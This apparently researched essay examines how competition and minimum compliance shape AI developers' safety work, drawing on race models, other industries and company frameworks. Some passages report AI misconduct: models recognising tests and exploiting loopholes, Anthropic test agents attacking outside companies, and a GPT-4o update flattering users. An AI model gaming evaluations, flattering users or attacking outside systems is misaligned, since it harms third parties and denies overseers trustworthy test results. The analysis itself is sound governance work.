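Papers on this model define p differently. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) again uses it for the risk of disaster, with the same thresholds. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses it for the chance of avoiding disaster. On that definition, the teams prefer safety when p is below 1/s, or 67%, and careful behaviour spreads when p is below 1/(3s), or 22%. The paper prints these inequalities the other way round, apparently by mistake.

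### What changes the thresholds

Han and colleagues find that the range of conflict widens with more teams, because it becomes more likely that at least one is careless. With five teams, the upper threshold in the calculation above rises from 78% to about 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%.

If the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and careful behaviour wins out at a risk of 60%. The conflict can even reverse, with teams being more careful than is good for them. Frontier developers talk as if the prize were near. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was on a path towards AI that improves itself, and OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

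The model may make carelessness look more attractive than it is, because it assumes that a careful team gets nothing against a careless one, even if the careless team has a disaster. If the careful team won the prize in that case, the upper threshold would fall from 78% to about 54%.

Han and colleagues also count only the racers' own gains as social welfare, which makes the conflict look smaller. If a disaster also hurts bystanders, the risk above which society should prefer safety falls below 33%, but the teams have no more reason to be careful than before. Benefits to the public from getting the technology sooner would raise that threshold.

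Nobody has measured s or p for a real developer, and real competition may have no finishing line. The model is mainly useful for showing that firms can race carelessly even when they would all prefer a careful race.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game online in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company one step. An unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that risk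 was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, although their own analysis of the game implied that cautious strategies should win out only at 90%. A separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. These results are a reason not to treat the thresholds in the race model as forecasts of what people will do.

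The players seemed to respond more to each other. When two players were level, one who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead.

However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Their advice to reduce competitive pressure is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

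### Why foresight is easier to cut than other safety work

The race model treats safety as a single activity, but a company can cut some kinds of safety work more easily than others. A filter against a known attack works as soon as the company installs it, and testers can measure how many attacks it stops. A study of how chatbots affect children's learning might take two years. By then the company will have released several new models, and if it has lost the race, the results will be of little use to it.

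It is hard to prove that foresight prevented a harm, so when managers set the budget, the people who do this work have little evidence of their value compared with engineers who can show exactly how much faster they made the model.

Rivals can also use what a company learns. Suppose an unforeseen harm would cost each of five developers $3 million, and discovering it in time would cost $5 million. Together they would save $15 million, but a company that did the work alone would spend $5 million to save itself $3 million. It could keep its findings secret, but warning users or changing the product might reveal them.

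The teams in the race model also know p. Nobody knows p for a novel harm, and a company would learn it through foresight. A developer that cuts foresight work will probably underestimate the danger, which will make further cuts look reasonable.

Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, suggests an opposite effect. Economists had usually expected firms to do less research if rivals could learn from it. But in their equation, the more knowledge leaks out of other firms, the more a firm gains from each increase in its absorptive capacity. For example, if every developer published twice as much about the harms it had found, a psychologist at any one of them would have twice as much to draw on.

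This incentive could lead companies to hire people who understand harms, but it gives them less reason to be the first to search for a new one. It also depends on other companies continuing to search and publish, because companies have less to learn from each other if they all cut back.

### Evidence from car tests, protein research and airlines

Researchers have measured the effect of competition on quality in several fields. In New York State, for example, private garages test vehicle emissions at a price the state sets. They have a reason to be lenient, because a driver whose car fails is less likely to come back for other repairs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. For each extra competitor within 0.2 miles, a site passed about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was about four times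 as strong at newly opened sites as at established ones.

Busy areas might have better-maintained cars, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a university. These sites did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Leniency increased mainly for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

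This case resembles AI in that customers get what they want while other people are harmed, here by breathing the pollution. Competition had the most effect where cheating was easiest, which is a bad sign for foresight, since outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has tried to foresee harm. But the garages were breaking a clear rule about a known harm, which is different from failing to look for an unknown one. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that also linked fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by car makers.

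Scientists race to publish first. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used a public database that scores every protein structure for quality, and estimated how important each project had looked at the outset. Projects near the top of these estimates were about 60% more likely to be part of a race than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

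Important proteins might also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared these scientists with government-funded groups that aimed to map many kinds of protein and cared less about publishing first. By that comparison, racing lowered the quality of the most important projects by about 0.4 standard deviations.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein told some structural biologists that another team was probably working on the same project, and told others that probably nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months, and the second in 17. The first group also planned about 3% fewer quality checks overall, and 5 to 10% fewer of the demanding ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Only about a tenth of the scientists they contacted completed the survey, and answers about an imaginary project may not match real conduct. The two kinds of evidence are consistent, though,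 and a larger survey found similar effects in most other sciences.

Competitors can overestimate the danger of losing. According to iSchools, which quotes the Kellogg article, Hill and Stein surveyed 877 structural biologists and found that they significantly overestimated how likely they were to be beaten and how much it would hurt them. AI developers may do the same, especially if they work in secret and have to guess how far ahead their rivals are.

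Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by working out the same structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A developer can similarly repair a model that flatters its users, but not an irreversible harm.

The evidence from airlines is less clear. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it was not just because well-run airlines are both safe and profitable. But Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines.

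Rose measured airlines' finances rather than competition between them. The closest her data come to a test of competition is the period after 1978, when the United States ended most economic regulation of airlines. Accident risk did not rise afterwards. Federal safety rules stayed in force, which fits Askell and colleagues' explanation for the drug industry.

Companies with worse finances do not always have more accidents. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, and became less likely as profits moved away from it in either direction. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a target is just within reach. If so, a company may be at greatest risk of an accident just before a financial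 milestone such as a stock market listing, which both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for in 2026.

### Evidence from AI companies

The OpenAI emails are firsthand evidence about testing and speed. But the public knows about them only through a newspaper's report, and the executives reportedly cited the release schedule, not a rival. The report also does not show how much longer OpenAI would have tested under less pressure.

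Former employees have made broader complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now campaigns on AI safety, said in September 2026 that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were "moving fast and breaking things" in pursuit of market share, according to Hindustan Times. An Anthropic researcher resigned the same week over the danger of self-improving AI. Both have inside knowledge, but their statements are too general to show which tests a company shortened or dropped. Employees who think the pace is reasonable also have less reason to speak publicly.

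Days after the resignation, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI business made a similar point, each agreeing that development needed to slow down. This fits the situation that Askell and colleagues describe, where every company would prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone. But such statements are easy to make, and some sceptics suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay going public.

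Some failures at these companies have explanations other than competition. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's researchers at first took it as proof that their own approach was safer. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies, because Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Haste may have contributed, but careful people also make this kind of mistake.

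Developers have also slowed down or added safeguards while competing. OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the companies were already tracking these hazards. A company could protect that work from competitive pressure and still cut its search for new hazards.

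Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A developer may therefore learn less from the same amount of testing than it did two years ago.

This evidence fits the theory but is too weak to confirm it. No one has compared the same developer under more and less competitive pressure. If companies published how many days they tested each model, and what testers wanted to do but had no time for, researchers could check whether testing shrank when a rival had just released a model.

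### When competition rewards safety

Customers can make safety profitable if they can recognise it. A bank that wants to use a model on its accounts can question the developer, run its own tests and refuse to sign. It also has a lot to lose if the model leaks its data. Developers compete hard for business customers, so they have good reason to anticipate harms such as data leaks.

Bennett and colleagues found that competition did not make garages more lenient towards luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch to another garage. A developer may likewise feel less pressure to please firms that have built their software around its model than to please individuals, who can easily switch chatbots. But those firms would also find it harder to leave after a safety failure.

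Reputation and liability also encourage foresight, within limits. A publicised accident can drive away a developer's customers, and a lawsuit can cost it money. But Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the evidence on how much safety failures damage a firm's reputation is complicated, and that it was uncertain who would be liable when an autonomous system hurt a member of the public.

A developer can also advertise its safety, and rivals may have to match it. But buyers reward safety they can see, such as a high score on a standard test or a low rate of harmful answers. They cannot easily tell whether a company has looked for harms that nobody has listed, and they have little reason to ask about harms to other people. No customer would have chosen a different model because of a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Companies could therefore compete hard on safety while spending very little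 on foresight.

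## Why do firms settle for minimum compliance?

Buyers, regulators, auditors and courts mostly reward the safety they can see. A company therefore has good reason to do the safety work named in a rule or in its own published promises, and much less reason to do more. Competition and the ways outsiders check a company's work both add to the temptation to do only that. AI developers also write many of their own rules.

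### One hazard handled two ways

A chatbot's safety training can weaken over a long conversation. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives this as an example of people using a product in ways its developers did not expect. Suppose a rule requires a developer to test how its chatbot responds to people in distress. The developer sends 1,000 distressed messages, each in a new conversation, and finds that the chatbot responds well to 990. It files the result and has complied with the rule without testing any long conversations.

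Suppose an employee reads users' complaints and notices that the worst answers come hours into a conversation. Her team writes a test in which the user shows distress only after 200 messages, and the chatbot responds well in 800 of 1,000 cases. The company adds long conversations to its list of hazards, sets a pass mark for them and changes the product before the next release.

A company that tests its model only in short conversations does the minimum, and its file contains a score of 99%. If another company does the adaptive safety work of testing long conversations too, its file contains both the 99% and a score of 80%. A regulator who saw only the files might well prefer the first company.

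### What an auditor can check

An auditor can confirm that a company ran a required test, because the test leaves a date, a score and a signature. A search for unlisted hazards leaves much weaker evidence, since a team that looks hard for a year and finds nothing has little more to show than one that barely looked. Managers who expect outsiders to judge them by their records will tend to assign staff to the required tests.

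Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is a reasonable focus because it is usually clear whether a company followed a procedure, but a company could pass every year while overlooking the same hazard.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders could do much more at present. Companies do not state their claims about risk in a standard form that someone could verify or refute, and a good score on a test of a model's alignment may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She thinks the science is less advanced than talk of auditing suggests.

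Required tests also take time from other work. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. In the same revision, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, noting that they "may miss emerging risks".

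### Structures that leave the work unchanged

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and job titles because society expects them, whether or not they improve the work. Having them makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and support. Since following every formal rule could get in the way of the work, managers keep the rules loosely connected to the work and avoid inspecting the gap too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

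Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law. American civil rights law banned workplace discrimination but left employers unsure how to comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed that they were trying, whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges had come to accept such arrangements as evidence of compliance, so employers' own idea of what the law required became part of the law. Researchers use the term "symbolic compliance" for structures that show attention to a law without achieving its purpose.

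AI safety frameworks have a similar history. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, when no law required one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In announcing the latest major revision of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says governments in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that these laws leave companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to do the checking. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the fuller frameworks that companies published as the legal deadlines approached have "weak teeth".

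But a formal structure can also change the work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's policy, describes how in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Making a model hard to trick into helping with biological weapons required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. The written policy gave them a common goal, and an officer met with them regularly to keep the work moving. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy. He has an interest in saying so, but he also criticises the policy's effects elsewhere, which makes his account more believable.

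Even a company that wants to comply may miss a rule's purpose. The Knight essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that company routines can skew compliance by "filtering out the very information about risk and change that regulation seeks to identify". For example, if an AI company gives a new legal duty to the team that runs its benchmarks, the team will probably respond by creating another benchmark.

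### Finding a hazard creates a duty

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer describe how the oil industry separates known risks from unknown ones. A risk is known if a company has formally documented it, along with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit decision to accept it. Companies investigate accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones.

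The system works because somebody has to answer for every documented risk, but that may also make people reluctant to document risks. Once a hazard is on record, a manager must spend money, delay a product, or sign a decision to do nothing, which a lawyer may later read out in court. The employee who reported it may also have to fix it. A company can avoid all this by not looking for hazards, even if everyone acts in good faith. A manager with ten known problems and a small budget has an understandable reason not to pay for a search for more.

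Strict promises can make this worse. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the company would have had to slow down if a model crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but the people under this pressure also decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

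Collman and colleagues think the incentive to do the minimum is strongest for estimates of total risk. In their view, an honest estimate would show how reckless it is to build ever more capable models and would discourage investors, so companies avoid making one. They believe superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, and less pessimistic people will expect a less alarming estimate. But companies would have this incentive even if the risk were moderate, since none gains investors by publishing a number that its rivals have not published.

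### Which risks get onto the list

Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. The documents are dated and old versions survive, so they show how each company's choice of risks changed. Maynard names four filters that decide which risks tend to remain in the frameworks that companies write for themselves. A risk is likely to stay if the company can test for it (measurability), if it could be catastrophic (severity), if others can check how the company handles it (auditability), and if handling it does not put the company too far behind its rivals (competitive cost).

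Maynard calls the risks these filters miss "orphan risks". He uses "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. Sudden, easily quantified risks appear both in companies' voluntary frameworks and in the documents the law requires. Companies write fluently about harmful manipulation when legally required to, but most leave it out of their voluntary frameworks.

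OpenAI states two of the filters openly. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify how AI would cause the harm.
- It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can test for the capability behind it.
- It is severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
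- It is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

A company cannot test for a harm it has not thought of, so a novel harm cannot meet these criteria. A slow loss of skills among schoolchildren would also fail them, because it causes no deaths and takes years. OpenAI says that it manages many lesser risks by other means, so a harm that fails the criteria may still be managed, but without the thresholds and promised responses that apply to the tracked risks.

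In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to satisfy new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a different set of risks:

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | To meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU |
| How large a harm counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |
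| Manipulation | Left out | Included, but without graded levels |
| When a model is too dangerous | At the highest level, OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy it unless further measures reduce the risk enough |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm than the voluntary one but sets a much weaker standard for them. Gallagher finds a similar difference at Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before California's law took effect. By her account, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

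Maynard's comparison shows which risks companies left out, but the documents are weaker evidence of why. Companies admit that they filter risks by measurability and severity, but none writes that it left out a risk because listing it would be too expensive, so competitive cost is the most speculative of the four filters. Maynard produced a draft of the paper with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, then spent three days rewriting it on his own.

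### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion, which covered the use of models to convince people to change their beliefs. Maynard recounts that persuasion, like the other three, had its own scale from low to critical.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It explained that the framework was for risks that met its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It thought many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.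 Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change in their headline as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

The same revision created Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promised to study these, develop ways to measure them, and review whether to track them. Nuclear and radiological risks moved there from the tracked list, but persuasion did not, so OpenAI had no published procedure for bringing it back. Maynard points out that the company still worked on persuasion, but at its own discretion, without thresholds or responses fixed in advance.

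Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The old persuasion category would probably not have caught this, because it covered a model's power to change people's beliefs, and the updated model mostly agreed with what users already believed.

Persuasion returned in OpenAI's May 2026 document as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, but Californian and European rules now influenced the list of risks. OpenAI called its approach "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area", although it had published a graded scale for persuasion two and a half years earlier. It estimates the probability and severity of the document's other three kinds of risk, but is still working out how to do this for manipulation.

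OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits the risk of manipulation better than testing before release. This argument has some merit, since the same essay may be harmless when one person posts it and part of a deception when 10,000 fake accounts do. But a company can also set thresholds for monitoring, such as the number of accounts that triggers an investigation, and OpenAI did not include any for manipulation.

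Anthropic also left persuasion out of its commitments. In the 2025 version of its policy, quoted by Collman and colleagues, the company recognised the danger of highly persuasive models but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues appreciate the candour but reject the reasoning, because poor understanding does not show that a risk is small. Leaving the risk out also reduces the pressure to understand it.

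### Adjusting safeguards to rivals

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework added a clause about competitors, which says that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's reason is that such a release could raise the risk to the world and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened, judge that changing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's to avoid a "race to the bottom".

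OpenAI is not the only company to do this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks refer, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the company widened that exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted them, but removed the sentence that September.

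Williams and colleagues accept that one careful company may protect nobody if criminals can use an equally capable model elsewhere, but they doubt that companies can apply this logic correctly. A developer struggles to measure its own model's abilities and knows even less about a rival's model, whose safeguards may be secret. They also observe that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

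The effect of relaxing safeguards also depends on how many users a company has. Suppose a careless rival has 5 million users and its model gives a dangerous answer in 10 out of every 100,000 conversations, while a careful company has 500 million users and a rate of 1 in 100,000. If each user has one conversation, the two models give 500 and 5,000 dangerous answers, or 5,500 in total. If the careful company relaxes to 9 in 100,000, it is still more protective than its rival, but the total rises to 45,500. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule this out if the company noticed the increase. Williams and colleagues also warn that small increases, each acceptable by itself, could add up over several adjustments.

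### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation on AI governance, describes Anthropic's original promise to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

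The company's main reason is that risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the careful ones would no longer be in a position to study the safety of the most advanced models. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest security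 standards without their help. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. Anthropic also promises to delay highly capable models as needed if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless rival, which is when models of AI races predict that developers will take the least care.

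Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that people who must carry out a measure they find unreasonable may work hard to meet "its letter rather than its spirit". He also worries that the old policy's emphasis on preventing model theft led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements to its general security. He does not think a company should slow down when others will not.

Critics accept part of this diagnosis. Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. But she concludes that companies cannot be trusted to write their own standards. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Collman and colleagues had already noticed that Anthropic no longer promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Before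 the revision, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework the highest score of the twelve they assessed, but that score was only 34%.

Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause, because it never faced the choice. A promise that a company can rewrite is weaker than a law, but it still makes the company explain itself in public. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

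### Companies as judges of their own rules

A company that writes its own rules also decides what they mean. Gallagher describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Outside critics said the rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording of its rules was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

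The framework's text mostly supports the critics. OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of High cybersecurity models, whether or not the models were autonomous. It mentioned long-range autonomy in the risk description next to that requirement, which may have caused the ambiguity. No outside body could settle the question before the release.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a clearer rule. In August 2025 it undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. That may be a coincidence, but a company that manages to a threshold would produce the same result.

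### Firms that do more than the rules require

Some firms do more than the legal minimum. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and found that many did better than their permits required. Some kept a margin below the legal limit so that an accident would not put them in breach, and some reduced smells that annoyed the neighbours. *Shades of Green* explains this partly by a "social licence", the need to keep the goodwill of local people and environmental groups who could make trouble for a mill. Managers' attitudes also helped to explain why some mills did better than others.

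The mills were less willing to go beyond the rules when doing so was expensive. The largest cuts in pollution came from costly equipment that regulation had pushed the whole industry to install. Neighbours could also smell the sulphur and see the pollution in the river, but the public would find it much harder to notice that a company has failed to imagine a harm. The study therefore suggests that AI companies will exceed the rules where the public can see the problem and the expense is manageable.

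AI companies' voluntary steps largely fit this pattern. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that some people doubted the model was so dangerous, but large firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Anthropic's project to use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The restriction cost Anthropic potential sales but brought it publicity and close work with major customers. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the wave of incidents in which models misbehaved during tests.

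These steps went well past minimum compliance, but they didn't address hazards that nobody had listed. They dealt with hacking, which experts had forecast for years, or with incidents that had already made the news.

### Is a short list neglect or sensible focus?

OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". A safety team has limited time, and a framework covering fifty risks might reduce its work to filling in forms. Karnofsky argues similarly that companies should seek the most risk reduction relative to the burden on the business, because burdensome rules with small benefits turn staff against safety work in general.

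Whether severity is the right filter depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, or one expected death a year. Suppose also that a chatbot with 500 million users contributes to one death a year for every 10 million users, or 50 deaths a year. Those scattered deaths would meet neither OpenAI's threshold nor the legal test of more than 50 deaths in a single incident, yet they would outnumber the expected deaths from the catastrophe by fifty to one. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100, it would cause 100 expected deaths a year, and the focus on catastrophe would be right even before counting irreversible harms.

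A short list of strict commitments is defensible on these grounds, as long as the company also has people looking for threats the list doesn't cover and a way to change the list based on what they find. Collman and colleagues compare the task to crossing a minefield, where companies should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones they cannot yet detect. They find that most frameworks try to address known threats and that some companies also work on detection, but that frameworks largely lack provisions for undetected threats.

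OpenAI's Research Categories are a partial answer, because they commit the company to study five capabilities it does not yet track and to consider whether its rules should change. But people had already identified all five as hazards. Sycophancy, which reached ChatGPT's users in the same month as the new framework, was neither a tracked capability nor a Research Category.

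## Which methods help people imagine harms that have not happened?

A company that wants to look beyond its list of hazards must be able to imagine new ones. In a 2003 chapter for designers, Anthony Adamski and Ron Westrum called this ability "requisite imagination" and described it as "the fine art of anticipating what might go wrong". A designer who has it can often tell where trouble is likely to come from, and therefore what to test. Several methods are meant to help ordinary teams do the same.

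People can fail to imagine an event for different reasons. Epstein's essay on risk analysis, *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, distinguishes events that nobody has thought of, ordinary faults that combine into a surprise (as at Three Mile Island), and events that people have thought of but dismissed as too unlikely. A method that helps with one kind may do little for the others.

Suppose a company plans to launch a companion chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds. The chatbot remembers what users tell it, messages anyone who has been away for a day, and shows a helpline number when a user seems to be in danger. The harms below are invented examples of what each method is likely to identify.

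### Pre-mortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting held at the start of a project. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone for a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have recorded them all, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

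Contractors at the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States have refined the premortem, according to *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a report by the energy contractors' group EFCOG. They ask people to imagine a failure so bad that they would avoid eye contact with a former colleague in the street. They also invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to question its assumptions.

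For the companion chatbot, the leader might ask the team to imagine that the app has closed after a year of lawsuits, and to write down why. An engineer writes that the software for spotting danger missed teenagers' slang. A lawyer writes that someone stole the chat logs. A designer who lost an argument months ago writes that the messages to absent users went out at midnight and kept children awake.

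Klein hopes to draw out answers like the designer's. In one of his examples, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said during the pre-mortem that an algorithm would run too slowly on military planners' laptops. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. A pre-mortem therefore works well when somebody in the room already knows or suspects the problem. It might have helped the OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. It will help less if nobody on the team knows much about teenagers.

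Klein's main evidence for the premortem is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". In the study, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's stronger claim has spread, and EFCOG tells its members that the technique increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

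Other experiments measured confidence, including one Collins describes in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Doing a pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, with an effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident, and neither experiment tested that.

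The best evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which Collins describes in more detail. Gallop randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams that used either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel that did not know which method a team had used scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and the pre-mortem teams produced significantly more risks that scored well on both. The plan came from a real project, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at finding a serious risk that its planners had missed. But there were only about 20 teams, of four to six people each, so a few unusually sharp teams could have made much of the difference.

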